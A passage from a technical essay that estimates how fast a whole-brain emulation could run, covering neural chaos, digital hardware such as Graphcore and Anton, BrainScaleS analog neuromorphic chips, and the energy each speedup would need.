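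If the same held for a human brain and only one neuron in a hundred contributed a direction of growing error, there would be 860 million such directions instead of nine. For each direction it corrects, Vargas and colleagues' method stores two lists at every point of the coarse time grid, each as long as the whole state of the system. On this evidence, a whole-brain emulation would gain little or nothing from the method.

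The result depends on the type of neuron, however. Monteforte and Wolf used theta neurons, which include the unstable start of a spike. Leaky integrate-and-fire networks leave it out, and *Reservoirs of Stability* (2011) found that all their relevant Lyapunov exponents were negative, even though their activity looked just as irregular. By Gonzalez and colleagues' criterion, such a network should be easy to compute in parallel. But the exponents describe only vanishingly small disturbances. A disturbance large enough to add or remove a spike can make even these networks' activity diverge, and an early guess at a brain's future activity would have many spikes wrong. An emulation with realistic ion channels would also include the start of the spike, so it would probably behave more like the theta neurons.

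Input makes networks less chaotic. *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks* found that time-varying input reduced the amount of chaos and the number of dimensions it occupied. In *Structured chaos shapes spike-response noise entropy in balanced neural networks* (2013), the combined activity of input-driven networks was at least ten times less variable than the behaviour of single cells suggested. Strong input may act like the measurements that keep an observer on course. A person thinking quietly about a problem would receive less of this input.

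Experiments on living cortex show that small disturbances grow. For *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, London, Roth and colleagues (2010) recorded from the region of rat cortex that processes whisker touch. They estimated that one extra spike in a neuron produced about 28 additional spikes in the neurons it connects to. If each of those produced 28 more, the fourth round would add over 600,000 spikes, eight times the number of neurons in the microcircuit. This overestimates the growth, because the targets overlap and inhibition suppresses some of the spikes. Even so, one wrong spike in a guessed trajectory could plausibly lead to errors throughout the detailed activity of a patch of cortex within tens of milliseconds.

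### Whether a typical trajectory is enough

A good reply to the argument from chaos is that a living brain never repeats its own spikes exactly, so an emulation only needs to follow a trajectory that this brain could have followed, not the exact one that the equations prescribe. London and colleagues calculated that amplified disturbances randomly shift membrane voltages by 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts, and they concluded that the cortex probably relies mainly on firing rates instead of exact spike times. Numerical errors well below that noise might make no difference to the person.

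Vargas and colleagues draw some mathematical support from the shadowing lemma. According to the lemma, for a wide class of chaotic systems, a computed trajectory with small mismatches at every step stays close to an exact trajectory of a slightly different problem, which may start from a slightly different state. The team therefore stops iterating when the mismatches are small, without checking whether the result matches a serial run.

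This relaxes the accuracy required of an emulation, but the slices still have to join up. If the second slice starts from a plausible state that the first did not lead to, the emulated person loses their train of thought. For a researcher working through a proof, each join would have to preserve whatever the brain uses to hold the argument so far. Because of noise, the guessed starting state can differ slightly from the state the previous slice will reach, perhaps by a few millivolts in each neuron, but it must be that close. Neuroscientists who want average firing rates need only statistical faithfulness, so they can run many short simulations side by side, but this raises throughput without making any one simulation faster.

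*Towards Scalable Parallel-in-Time Turbulent Flow Simulations* presents a method that lets the initial state shift and accepts any nearby trajectory that obeys the equations. This removes the exponential growth of errors, so the method can converge over long periods. But according to Vargas and colleagues, it also turns the simulation into a computationally demanding optimisation problem that needs a good guess for the entire period, and nobody had shown that it outperformed serial calculation on either the Lorenz or the Kuramoto-Sivashinsky equation.

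Tolerance for noise is more useful inside the chain. It would justify longer steps, like those of Tian and Zhou, and might let a machine ignore an occasional late spike instead of making every processor wait. This tolerance probably varies across the brain. Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015), in *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, recorded from mice as they touched objects with their whiskers. More than 70% of the spikes came in periods of milliseconds after a touch began, and their number often varied as little as is theoretically possible. *Critical Scaling of Novelty in the Cortex* describes an experiment in awake mice in which extra spikes in a single neuron set off responses across the surrounding network. The researchers could tell from those responses which neuron had been stimulated, so an emulation might have to preserve at least some of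 the effects of a single spike.

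## Processor clock rates and the time needed for one simulation step

Because the steps of a brain simulation have to run in order, an emulated brain can go no faster than the machine gets through one step. A processor divides time into clock cycles, and in each cycle its circuits do a small piece of work and pass on the result. If the clock runs at f cycles per second and a step takes c cycles, the step lasts c/f seconds. It moves the brain forward by one timestep, Δt, so

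S = f × Δt / c

If each simulation step covers 0.1 milliseconds of brain time, a 2 GHz processor has 200,000 clock cycles per step when running in real time, and 200,000/S cycles per step when running at S times real time.

| S | Time for one 0.1 ms step | Cycles at 2 GHz |
|---|---|---|
| 22.7 | 4.4 microseconds | 8,800 |
| 100 | 1 microsecond | 2,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 nanoseconds | 200 |
| 2,000 | 50 nanoseconds | 100 |
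| 1,000,000 | 0.1 nanoseconds | 0.2 |

The Graphcore record run took about 8,100 cycles per step at a clock rate of 1.85 GHz. A 2 GHz machine that needed only 100 cycles per step would reach S = 2,000, and one that needed a single cycle would reach S = 200,000. No processor with a clock rate of a few gigahertz can therefore reach S = 1,000,000 with timesteps of this length.

### Why clocks stopped getting faster

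For about thirty years, designers could raise the clock rate, f, by making transistors smaller. The power a transistor uses when it switches is proportional to C × V² × f, where C is its capacitance (how much charge it takes to switch it) and V is the supply voltage. Halving a transistor's dimensions halves C, allows half the voltage, and lets the transistor switch twice as fast. Its power falls to a quarter (½ × ¼ × 2), and so does its area. A chip of the same size can then hold four times as many transistors and run them twice as fast without giving off more heat. This rule is called Dennard scaling, after Robert Dennard, who described it with colleagues in 1974. Perez, Thompson and colleagues (2024) note in *Breaking the mold* that clock rates rose about tenfold per decade from 1970 to 2005.

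The rule failed because voltages stopped falling. A transistor conducts when the voltage on its control terminal passes a threshold, but a little current leaks through even when it is off. If designers lower the supply voltage and keep the threshold, the transistor switches slowly. If they lower the threshold too, leakage grows about tenfold for every 60 to 100 millivolts of reduction. By the mid-2000s leakage consumed a large share of the power in many chips, and supply voltages levelled off at roughly one volt. At a fixed voltage, halving a transistor's dimensions and doubling its clock rate leaves its power unchanged but quarters its area, so the chip gives off four times as much heat per square millimetre. Manufacturers held clock rates steady and used the extra transistors for more cores and wider arithmetic units.

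The effect is visible in Anton, a series of computers that D. E. Shaw Research built to simulate the motion of atoms in proteins and other molecules. *The Anton 3 ASIC* (Adams, Batson and colleagues, 2021) compares its three generations of chips. Between 2007 and 2020 the number of transistors per square millimetre rose about a hundredfold, so each transistor became about ten times narrower. The clock rate rose threefold, from 0.97 to 2.8 GHz, while power per square millimetre rose eightfold. Under Dennard scaling, the clock rate could have risen tenfold with no increase in power per square millimetre. Some of the increase in power was a design choice, since the newer chips do far more work per cycle.

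The clock rates of general-purpose processors have hardly changed since 2005. Perez and colleagues put them at or below 3 GHz over that period, although some desktop chips run at 5 GHz or more for short periods. An Intel server chip from 2013, one of two that Cremonesi, Hager and colleagues used for the tests in *Analytic Performance Modeling and Analysis of Detailed Neuron Simulations* (2019), runs at 2.2 GHz. The server processor in a 2025 entry of the Digital Research Alliance of Canada's *Molecular Dynamics Performance Guide* runs at 2.4 GHz.

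Single cores have improved mainly by doing more in each cycle. Each core of the 2013 chip could do at most 8 double-precision operations per cycle, compared with 32 for the newer Intel chip in the same tests. But a core reaches these rates only when it applies the same operation to several numbers at once, and much of a brain simulation doesn't have that form.

### Reading memory

The largest differences in cycles per step come from where the machine keeps its data. Fast on-chip memory (SRAM) takes up a lot of chip area. External memory (DRAM) is much cheaper per byte but sits on separate chips. A Graphcore core reads its own SRAM in six cycles, or about 3 nanoseconds. A server processor typically waits about 100 nanoseconds for DRAM, or 200 cycles at 2 GHz.

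At S = 1,000, that single read would take up the whole step. Delivering a spike needs at least two reads, one after the other, to find where the neuron's synapses are stored and then fetch them, so a spike due in the next step would limit S to 500. Processors can avoid much of this waiting by starting many reads at the same time, and a program can fetch the synapses with longer delays during later steps. Neither method helps when a spike is due in the next step and the address for one read depends on the result of another.

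Reading long lists in order avoids most of the waiting, but moving the data still takes time. Cremonesi and colleagues timed a simple loop that multiplies each number in one list by a constant and adds a number from another. On one core of the newer Intel chip, the same arithmetic took 0.39 cycles per result when the lists were in the nearest cache and 4.3 cycles when they were in main memory.

Keeping everything in SRAM solves this for small networks. Cerebras makes processors the size of a whole silicon wafer, in which each core has memory it can read in a single cycle. Its current chip, the WSE-3, has 44 gigabytes of SRAM, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). At the seven bytes per synapse of the Graphcore run, it could hold about 21 microcircuits. The 150 trillion synapses of a human-scale network would need about 24,000 wafers. Cerebras's external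 memory, up to 1.2 million gigabytes, could hold them all, but the cores would then have to fetch them from outside the wafer.

### Delivering spikes and updating neurons

Spike delivery was the slowest phase in the Graphcore run, even though every synapse was in SRAM, because the buffer slots that a spike adds to are scattered and a core cannot process a row of them together. Schöfmann and colleagues also tried storing synapse strengths in 16 bits. This halved the memory used for the strengths but saved no time, because the cores spent additional cycles realigning the data.

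Each core takes one instruction from each of its six threads in turn. A thread's last memory read finishes before its next turn, so the six-cycle delay wastes no cycles as long as all the threads have work. But each thread gets only about 1,400 turns in an 8,100-cycle step. If handling one synapse takes ten instructions, the average thread, with 2.7 synapses, needs about 160 cycles for them, which corresponds to S ≈ 1,100. The busiest thread, with 18, needs about 1,100 cycles, which corresponds to S ≈ 170. The lower value applies because the step can't end until the busiest thread finishes.

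Schöfmann and colleagues reduced the imbalance by spreading each type of neuron evenly over the groups of cores. The worst imbalances remained, because individual neurons fire in bursts and some have more targets than others. Graphcore's software also makes the cores synchronize after every operation, so they have to wait for the slowest one several times in each step.

Branched neurons add another chain of dependent operations. According to Cremonesi and colleagues, at every step the simulator calculates the currents through ion channels and synapses, solves a set of linear equations that link neighbouring compartments, and then updates the channels. The usual method for solving the equations goes through the compartments in order from the tips of the branches to the root, and then back out. If the longest path has 100 compartments and each takes ten cycles in each direction, the chain takes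 2,000 cycles, which limits S to 100 at 2 GHz. With five compartments, it takes at most 100 cycles. Combining the links in pairs, as DEER does, would shorten the chain but require more arithmetic, so this limit isn't absolute. Cremonesi and colleagues recommend processors with few cores, a high clock rate and wide arithmetic units as the most cost-effective hardware for detailed neurons, and found that cache size made little difference to most of the calculations.

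### How quickly Anton 3 completes a step

Molecular dynamics is a useful comparison because it has a similar structure to brain emulation. At each step, the computer calculates the force on every atom from the current positions of other atoms, then moves all the atoms. Each step depends on the one before and requires every chip to get data from other chips. Scientists want to run billions of steps in sequence, so designers of molecular dynamics computers have spent decades reducing the time per step.

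Most of the rates below come from a list of speed records compiled by Perez and colleagues. *Anton 3* (Shaw and Moraes, 2021) gives a rate of 100 microseconds of simulated time per day for a million atoms on the largest Anton 3 machine. The simulations in *The Dynamics of a Highly Curved Membrane Revealed by All-atom Molecular Dynamics* (2022) used steps of 2.5 femtoseconds (millionths of a nanosecond) on Anton 2. If Anton 3 uses the same step, it completes 40 billion steps a day, or about 463,000 per second. The last column gives the speed factor of a brain simulation that completed 0.1-millisecond steps at the same rate.

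| Machine | Size of model | Steps per second | Time per step | Equivalent S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anton 1, 512 chips | 24,000 atoms | 87,500 | 11.4 microseconds | 9 |
| Anton 2, 512 chips | 24,000 atoms | 404,000 | 2.5 microseconds | 40 |
| Anton 3, 64 chips | 24,000 atoms | 980,000 | 1.0 microseconds | 98 |
| Anton 3, 512 chips | 1 million atoms | 463,000 | 2.2 microseconds | 46 |
| Cerebras WSE-2, 1 wafer | 200,000 atoms | 1,144,000 | 0.9 microseconds | 114 |
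| Graphcore Bow, 4 processors | 77,169 neurons | 227,000 | 4.4 microseconds | 22.7 |

The Anton 1 figure dates from the year before the machine first ran, so it is presumably a projection. Conventional computers have stayed between 10,000 and 100,000 steps per second since about 2010, which would correspond to S = 1 to 10 for an emulated brain.

Anton 3 completes a step in about 2,900 clock cycles, compared with about 11,000 for Anton 1. Better circuits therefore helped more than the faster clock did, but they have reached the point of diminishing returns. Each Anton 3 chip can compute at most about 2,100 pairwise forces per cycle. If each of the 24,000 atoms is within range of 200 others, 64 chips running at that peak rate would finish the pairwise forces in under 20 cycles. Nearly all of the step is spent on other work, such as communicating positions and forces, synchronizing, and calculating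 other kinds of force.

On the wafer, too, adding cores per atom gave a less than proportional speedup. The WSE-2, the predecessor of the WSE-3, has 850,000 cores and reached 704,000 steps per second in an earlier run with about one core per atom. Using about four cores per atom raised the rate by only 62%. Even so, *Breaking the Molecular Dynamics Timescale Barrier Using a Wafer-Scale System* (2024) reports that runs with one core per atom completed 179 times as many steps per second as Frontier, a supercomputer built from graphics processors.

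### What dedicated circuits can and cannot remove

Anton 3 gets much of its speed by cutting out the communication software that helps make a hop on an ordinary cluster take about a microsecond. On Anton 3, a message writes its data directly into the receiving core's memory and adds one to a hardware counter. The core's read of that data completes when the counter reaches the expected number. In *The Specialized High-Performance Network on Anton 3*, Shim, Greskamp and colleagues (2022) measured a delay of as little as 55 nanoseconds between cores on neighbouring chips. On average, a message took about 56 nanoseconds plus 34 nanoseconds for each hop.

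That is faster than the 100 nanoseconds per hop that Kauth and colleagues took as the minimum for their billion-neuron machine. Two Anton hops take about 124 nanoseconds in total, which would allow S = 800 if the chips did nothing else. A machine with a million nodes would be somewhat slower, because some of its cables would be long.

Anton 3 also has dedicated circuits for synchronization. Its routers merge the signals that mark the end of each chip's messages, so a core needs only one signal to confirm that all the messages have arrived. Synchronizing 128 chips this way takes 504 nanoseconds. A brain simulation that synchronized this way once per 0.1-millisecond step could not exceed S = 198, even if its arithmetic took no time. Waiting only for chips one hop away takes about 143 nanoseconds and raises the limit to 700.

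Some of Anton's methods would not work for emulating a brain. Atoms move smoothly, so both ends of a link can predict an atom's next position from the last three and exchange only the small error. Together with a compact encoding of small numbers, this made whole simulations 1.2 to 1.6 times faster. Spikes are much harder to predict, and a spike message is already little more than an identity number. Atoms also interact mainly with their neighbours, 14 or 59 of them in the two metals that Perez and colleagues simulated, while a microcircuit neuron has 3,880 synapses with targets all over the network.

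On the WSE-2 wafer, a message moves one core per cycle. The cores form a square about 920 on each side, so a spike takes about 1,840 cycles to cross from corner to corner. If the clock ran at 1 GHz and the spike were due in the next timestep, S could not exceed 54. The microcircuit's synapses would fit in about 44,000 cores, a square of 210 on each side, which would raise the limit to about 240.

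In other respects a brain is easier to simulate than a protein. Only about 25 of the microcircuit's neurons send a spike in a given step, while every atom's position changes. A spiking network also needs only one exchange of data per step, whereas Anton needs two, one to send out positions and one to return forces. A chip designed for neurons could give each neuron its own adders and small memory, and its routers could look up a spike's destinations without running any instructions.

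The chain of about 15 operations that updates a neuron would remain. At eight cycles per operation and Anton 3's 2.8 GHz, it would take 43 nanoseconds. Adding 55 nanoseconds for a message to the next chip gives 98 nanoseconds per step, or S ≈ 1,000. This estimate leaves out the time needed to read the synapses, wait for the busiest neuron and send messages beyond the next chip. Keeping the most urgent connections on one chip would avoid some of the 55 nanoseconds. But even with no other delays, a chain taking one cycle per operation would reach only S ≈ 19,000 at 2.8 GHz, compared with 13,000 at 2 GHz.

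## Analog circuits built to run faster than neurons

A digital processor needs a chain of about 15 operations to calculate a neuron's voltage at each step. In an analog circuit, current flowing onto a capacitor changes the voltage directly, following the same equation the processor would have to solve. With suitable components, the voltage changes thousands of times faster than in a living neuron. Engineers call this accelerated analog emulation. The best-developed example is BrainScaleS, a line of machines from Heidelberg University. The first generation runs about 10,000 times faster than biology and the second about 1,000 times. The digital record for the cortical microcircuit is only 22.7 times real time, but the analog machines have run much smaller networks.

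### How a capacitor solves the membrane equation

Between spikes, the voltage V of a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron obeys

C dV/dt = −g (V − E) + I

Here C is the membrane's capacitance, g is the conductance through which charge leaks away, E is the resting voltage and I is the current from the synapses. Without input, the voltage covers 63% of the distance back to E in a time τ = C/g, called the membrane time constant.

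*An Accelerated LIF Neuronal Network Array* (Aamir, Stradmann and colleagues, 2018) describes a second-generation circuit with a capacitor of 2.36 picofarads (trillionths of a farad). With a leak conductance of 236 nanosiemens, τ is 10 microseconds. In a living neuron τ is often around 10 milliseconds, so the circuit runs at S = 1,000. A leak ten times as strong, or a capacitor a tenth the size, would give S = 10,000. The designers also have to shorten the decay of synaptic input and the pause after each spike by the same factor, or the circuit would behave like a different neuron.

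*Accelerated Analog Neuromorphic Computing* (Schemmel, Billaudelle and colleagues, 2020) describes a circuit that adds up its input as electric currents rather than with digital arithmetic. Each synapse that receives a spike produces a current pulse lasting 4 nanoseconds, with a height proportional to the synapse's strength. All the excitatory synapses in a column share one wire to their neuron, and their currents add up on it. The charge then drains from the wire over about 2 microseconds, which reproduces a biological synaptic current lasting about 2 milliseconds. When the membrane voltage reaches the threshold, the circuit sends out a digital pulse and resets the voltage.

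Analog circuits have no timestep, because their voltages have a value at every instant. Pehle, Billaudelle and colleagues (2022) write in *The BrainScaleS-2 Accelerated Neuromorphic System With Hybrid Plasticity* that "no differential equation gets solved" while the network runs. Spikes are still digital, and the second-generation chip aligns them with a 125 MHz clock. At S = 1,000, one clock tick is 8 microseconds of biological time, much shorter than the 100-microsecond timestep usually used to simulate the microcircuit.

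Branched neurons also benefit from the analog chip, where resistors connect the circuits for neighbouring compartments and current flows through all of them at once, whereas a processor has to work through the compartments in order. *An Accelerated Analog Neuromorphic Hardware System Emulating NMDA- and Calcium-Based Non-Linear Dendrites* (2017) describes such compartments running at S = 1,000. Each compartment uses a neuron circuit, however, so a chip holds fewer branched neurons than simple ones.

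The 4-nanosecond pulses limit how much faster these circuits could run. At S = 1,000,000, a synaptic current that lasts 2 milliseconds in the brain would have to last 2 nanoseconds, half the length of the pulse that starts it. A millionfold analog machine would need much faster components, such as the superconducting circuits discussed later.

### Why the second generation is slower than the first

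Small capacitors and strong currents make silicon circuits fast unless designers slow them down. According to *Memory and information processing in neuromorphic systems* (2015), the BrainScaleS engineers wanted more precise analog circuits, so they ran their transistors at relatively large currents. With small capacitors, those currents gave time constants too short for real-time operation. Neurogrid, an analog machine from Stanford University, runs in real time by using much weaker currents.

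The first generation, BrainScaleS-1, uses transistors with a feature size of 180 nanometres and typically runs at S = 10,000. The second, BrainScaleS-2, is slower, although its newer 65-nanometre process could have made it faster. The most likely reasons are communication and learning.

Every neuron's firing rate rises with the speed factor, S. A neuron that fires 10 times per second in the brain fires 100,000 times per second at S = 10,000 and 10,000 times at S = 1,000, so the slower machine has a tenth as many spikes to carry. According to *Large-Scale Neuromorphic Spiking Array Processors*, the high spike rates shaped most of the first generation's design, and a 100-nanosecond delay at S = 10,000 corresponds to 1 millisecond of biological time. The slower machine tolerates delay better because the same delay at S = 1,000 corresponds to only 0.1 milliseconds.

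The first generation could change its synapses only by a fixed rule based on spike timing, which Schemmel and colleagues call its main shortcoming. They wanted a processor on each chip that could run any learning rule, but at 180 nanometres it would have taken too much space from the neurons and synapses. The move to 65 nanometres made room for one. A processor running at 100 MHz, as on an early prototype, has 100,000 clock cycles per biological second at S = 1,000 but only 10,000 at S = 10,000, so a slower network leaves more time to compute synaptic changes.

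### How many neurons fit on a chip

An analog circuit has to represent its neuron continuously, so it cannot simulate several neurons in turn as a digital circuit can. The number of neuron and synapse circuits in the hardware therefore limits the size of the network, and the synapse circuits usually run out first.

A BrainScaleS-1 wafer is 20 centimetres across and holds 384 chips with about 200,000 neuron circuits and 43 million synapses. Each neuron circuit has 220 synapses, but users can join up to 64 circuits into one neuron with about 14,000 synapses. A neuron with 10,000 synapses needs 46 circuits, so the wafer has room for about 4,300 such neurons. Kauth and colleagues similarly estimate that it can hold 4,000 to 5,000 neurons with a biological number of inputs.

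A BrainScaleS-2 chip has 512 neuron circuits with 256 synapses each, or 131,072 synapses in total. The microcircuit's neurons have 3,880 synapses on average, so each would need 16 circuits. A chip could therefore hold 32 neurons, and the whole model would need about 2,400 chips. Dividing the model's 300 million synapses by the number on a chip gives almost 2,300, and Schöfmann and colleagues estimate over 2,000.

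### A biological year in 53 minutes

In *Demonstrating the Advantages of Analog Wafer-Scale Neuromorphic Hardware* (2024), Schmidt, Grübl and colleagues ran a reduced version of the microcircuit on one BrainScaleS-1 wafer. The network covered more than a year of biological time in 53 minutes. Simulating that year on the fastest digital machine would take about 16 days.

The reduced network had 7,712 neurons and 2.4 million synapses, a tenth of the microcircuit's neurons and less than 1% of its synapses. It used only about 6% of the wafer's synapses, because the wiring could not connect the rest in the right pattern and the software that assigned neurons to circuits was not optimal. To compensate for the missing input, the team strengthened the remaining synapses. They also had to switch to a different type of synapse, lengthen the shortest synaptic time constants and replace random background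 input with a constant current.

The network's firing rates were comparable to those in a NEST simulation of the same reduced model and remained stable over the year. The run showed that the hardware can sustain this speed, but the synapses were fixed, so the network could not learn.

The network's small size accounts for much of the wafer's speed advantage over digital machines, so synaptic events per second are a fairer comparison. Schmidt and colleagues calculated 162 billion per second for their wafer, about seven times the roughly 22 billion per second of the Graphcore record run. The wafer also ran 440 times faster, using 25-year-old manufacturing technology.

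Short runs lose most of the speedup to overhead. Setting up a network for the first time takes about a minute. After that, changing the inputs or synapse strengths and running 10 seconds of biological time takes about 10 seconds of real time, of which the emulation takes one millisecond. If every run had 10 seconds of overhead, it would have to cover about three hours of biological time to average S = 1,000. The links off the wafer are also a bottleneck. In tests of another network at high firing rates, the team recorded spikes from only 30 neurons because the links could not carry more.

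### Variation between circuits

Manufacturing leaves small differences between transistors that should be identical. These rarely matter in a digital circuit, where a slightly weak 1 still counts as a 1, but in an analog circuit they change how the neuron behaves. Aamir and colleagues set the neurons on their test chips to a membrane time constant of 10 microseconds and found that the actual values had a standard deviation of 41%.

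Calibration removes most of this variation. The team measured how each circuit responded to its settings and then chose settings for each one, which reduced the spread to 4.5%. Calibration worked less well for slow neurons. At a target of 20 microseconds, the spread was still 11.5% and some circuits could not reach the target. The designers wanted to cover biological time constants from 7 to 50 milliseconds, or 7 to 50 microseconds at S = 1,000, so the slowest neurons were out of the prototype's range.

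Aamir and colleagues also gave the same input spikes to one circuit, adjusted by hand, and to a software model of the neuron. The two fired at similar times, but their voltages differed by 45 millivolts (root mean square), about a sixth of the distance from rest to threshold. Circuits also drift with temperature and age. Pehle and colleagues therefore designed the later chip so that its own processors could calibrate all its neurons in parallel, which keeps calibration time from growing with the size of the machine.

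Errors of about 5% in each neuron's time constant might matter in an emulation of a particular person, but nobody has measured how much error a whole person's brain tolerates. Other limits are harder to remove by calibration. Synapse strengths have 16 possible values in the first generation and 64 in the second, compared with billions for the 32-bit numbers in the Graphcore run. The neuron circuits implement one family of models, the adaptive exponential integrate-and-fire neuron, which adds a gradual start to each spike and a slow adaptation to recent activity. If an emulation needed another type of ion channel, engineers would have to design a new chip.

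An analog run also never repeats exactly, because electrical noise differs each time. This makes the causes of errors much harder to find, but it probably matters little to the emulated person, since a living brain never repeats its spikes exactly either. Copying the emulation to a second machine is a bigger problem. The synapse strengths are digital and easy to copy, but the second machine would have its own component errors, so its operators would have to calibrate it separately before it could run the same mind.

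### What happens when spikes leave the chip

Analog circuits are still limited by communication. At a speedup of S = 1,000, a spike that takes 1 millisecond to reach its target in the brain must arrive within 1 microsecond.

*The BrainScaleS-2 multi-chip system* (Ilmberger and Schemmel, 2025) reports the latest measurements, from four chips linked through reprogrammable chips (FPGAs). Each spike went from its own chip to an FPGA, through a central FPGA to a third one, and on to the target chip, which took 0.9 to 1.3 microseconds in total. The two links between FPGAs took 0.3 microseconds. Most of the rest was spent looking up addresses, passing signals between parts of the system with different clocks, and moving the spike on and off the analog chips. A trip this long allows S = 770 to 1,100 for a 1-millisecond delay, but only 77 to 110 for a 0.1-millisecond delay.

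A digital simulator slows down when spikes arrive late, because its processors wait for them. Analog neurons can't pause, so a late spike takes effect late, as if the synapse had a longer delay than the one in the brain. At S = 1,000, a spike that takes 1.3 microseconds to arrive turns a synaptic delay of 0.1 milliseconds into one of 1.3 milliseconds. The emulation would then be wrong, and its designers might not notice unless they compared it with a slower, exact simulation.

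Designers can avoid some of the distortion by keeping closely connected neurons on one chip. Running more slowly also helps, and Ilmberger and Schemmel point out that users can lower the speed factor within the range the circuits allow. The delay may have no effect on networks that pass signals in only one direction and have whole layers on each chip. The cortex has many short loops, so an emulation of it couldn't avoid the effects of the delay this way.

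The planned system would put 24 chips in one case, and a further layer of connections would link at least 120 chips. Those 120 chips would have about 61,000 neuron circuits and 15 million synapses, a twentieth as many synapses as the microcircuit. The further layer would add about 0.4 microseconds to the delay.

Earlier attempts to build larger machines have also progressed slowly. *BrainScaleS Large Scale Spike Communication using Extoll* (2021) described a plan to link first-generation wafers over a fast commercial network and to run the full microcircuit as one of the first examples. *Demonstrating BrainScaleS-2 Inter-Chip Pulse-Communication using EXTOLL* (2022) reported the first working version of such a link, between second-generation chips. *From Clean Room to Machine Room* (2023) described the largest analog network with individual synapses up to then, a chain of neuron groups that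 fire one after another, which ran on one wafer. The 2024 microcircuit run still used a single wafer.

### Learning experiments

Analog acceleration has been most useful for studying learning, which requires long runs or many repetitions and slows digital simulators considerably. In BrainScaleS-2, every synapse has a sensor that measures how closely its input spikes coincide with the neuron's output, and all the sensors work while the network runs at full speed. Processors on the chip read these measurements and update the synapse strengths a row at a time. According to Pehle and colleagues, each synapse in a moderate-sized network can provide tens of thousands of measurements per second, or tens per biological second at S = 1,000. If a learning rule takes too long to compute, the synapses change less often, but the neurons don't slow down.

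The group has used this for learning from reward, rules that keep firing rates stable, and "learning to learn", in which a program repeats whole learning trials to improve the learning rule. *Structural plasticity on an accelerated analog neuromorphic hardware system* (2019) describes a rule that removes weak synapses and tries new ones. The rule's computing time grows with the number of inputs each neuron has but not with the number of neurons, because the processor handles a whole row of synapses together.

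The time savings are large even for tiny networks. Aamir and colleagues tested how groups of neurons compete, using a ring of 20 neurons and two inhibitory ones on a chip with 32. They ran each of 240 input combinations ten times, for a tenth of a second per run. These four minutes of running time correspond to 2.8 days of biological activity. A digital simulator could also run a network of this size quickly, though probably not at S = 1,000 on an ordinary computer. These experiments used hundreds of neurons at most and simple tasks, whereas an emulated researcher would need a far larger network that learns for years.

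### Comparing analog and digital machines

The table compares the two BrainScaleS generations with the fastest digital run of the microcircuit. The last row divides an assumed 150 trillion synapses in a human brain by each machine's capacity, so it doesn't account for wasted synapses.

| | BrainScaleS-1 | BrainScaleS-2 | Graphcore, 4 processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed factor | About 10,000 | About 1,000 | 22.7 |
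| Network size | 7,712 neurons and 2.4 million synapses in the reduced microcircuit | 512 neuron circuits and 131,072 synapses per chip; four chips linked | 77,169 neurons and 300 million synapses |
| Synapses per neuron | 308 on average in the reduced microcircuit; up to 14,000 by joining circuits | 256 per circuit; more by joining circuits | 3,880 on average |
| Accuracy | Firing rates comparable with simulation of the reduced model | Time constants within about 5% for typical neurons after calibration | Activity statistics match NEST for the full model |
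| Reproducibility | Differs from run to run | Differs from run to run | Can repeat a run |
| Hardware for a human-scale network | 3.5 million wafers | 1.1 billion chips | 2 million processors |
| Effect of slow communication | Delays become longer than in the brain | Delays become longer than in the brain | The simulation slows down |

*The Operating System of the Neuromorphic BrainScaleS-1 System* (2020) lists two advantages of digital machines: repeatable behaviour and the freedom to run any neuron model. For brain emulation, the freedom to choose the model matters more, because nobody yet knows which details of a neuron an emulation needs. A digital machine with enough memory can also run a network too large for its arithmetic circuits, at a lower speed.

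The argument for analog machines is that their speed doesn't depend on the size of the network. *Characterization and Compensation of Network-Level Anomalies in Mixed-Signal Neuromorphic Modeling Platforms* (2014) attributes this to the circuits all working in parallel. The advantage should be greatest for branched neurons and for learning, the two cases that slow digital machines most. But the evidence for constant speed comes from networks on a single wafer or a few chips. In a larger machine, the neurons would run at the same speed but signals would take longer to travel between them, so beyond some size the network would no longer be a copy of the brain.

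Schmidt and colleagues recommend using digital simulators to explore different networks and analog hardware for long runs of the chosen one. The same division would suit an emulation project, which could use slow digital machines to find out how much detail a brain model needs before building analog chips to run it.

Aamir and colleagues expected a full-sized BrainScaleS-2 chip to measure 32 square millimetres, so the 1.1 billion chips in that design would cover roughly 37,000 square metres. Arranged in a square, they would span 190 metres on a side, about 1,100 times the length of a brain. If the machine kept the brain's layout, signal travel time would limit S to about 3,000 for axons that conduct at 60 metres per second, which allows S = 1,000 but not 10,000. At S = 1,000, for synapses with a 0.1-millisecond delay, spikes would have to travel between neighbouring chips in under 100 nanoseconds,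 down from about 1 microsecond. Matching Anton 3's 55-nanosecond delay would allow S = 1,800. Signalling limits therefore don't rule out a thousandfold analog emulation of simple neurons, but it would take nearly 300 million times as many chips as the largest BrainScaleS-2 system that Ilmberger and Schemmel have measured.

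## Energy use, heat removal and the size of the machine

A faster emulation delivers more spikes per real second, and every delivery takes energy. If the energy per synaptic event stays the same, the power that a machine needs is

power = synapses × firing rate × energy per event × S

An emulation at S = 1,000 therefore draws 1,000 times as much power as the same emulation in real time, and nearly all of that power turns into heat inside the machine. A larger machine sheds heat more easily, but signals take longer to cross it, so heat and signal delay together limit the speed more than either would alone.

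### Power for a human brain

Schöfmann and colleagues measured the energy used by their record microcircuit run. The four Graphcore processors used 11,362 joules to simulate 15 minutes of activity, in which the neurons fired about 223 million times. With 3,880 synapses per neuron, that comes to 13.16 nanojoules (billionths of a joule) per synaptic event. The run lasted about 40 seconds, so the processors together drew about 290 watts. Averaged over the 15 simulated minutes, simulating the tissue under one square millimetre of cortex took 12.6 watts, more than half of what an entire living brain uses.

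A human brain with 150 trillion synapses, whose neurons fired at the microcircuit's rate of 3.2 spikes per second, would have 480 trillion synaptic events per second. At 13.16 nanojoules each, they would take 6.3 megawatts.

| S | Power | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3 MW | 300,000 human brains |
| 100 | 630 MW | More than half the output of a large nuclear reactor |
| 1,000 | 6.3 GW | About six large reactors |
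| 1,000,000 | 6.3 TW | Nearly twice the world's average electricity generation |

The energy needed for a given amount of thinking doesn't depend on speed. A subjective year takes about 55 gigawatt-hours at any speedup S, which would cost $5.5 million at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. At S = 1,000, a power station would have to supply that energy in under nine hours.

### How far the estimate could move

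The number of synapses in the human cortex is uncertain. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), a paper on how much computation civilisations could perform, gives a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, which corresponds to 4 to 42 megawatts for an emulation running in real time.

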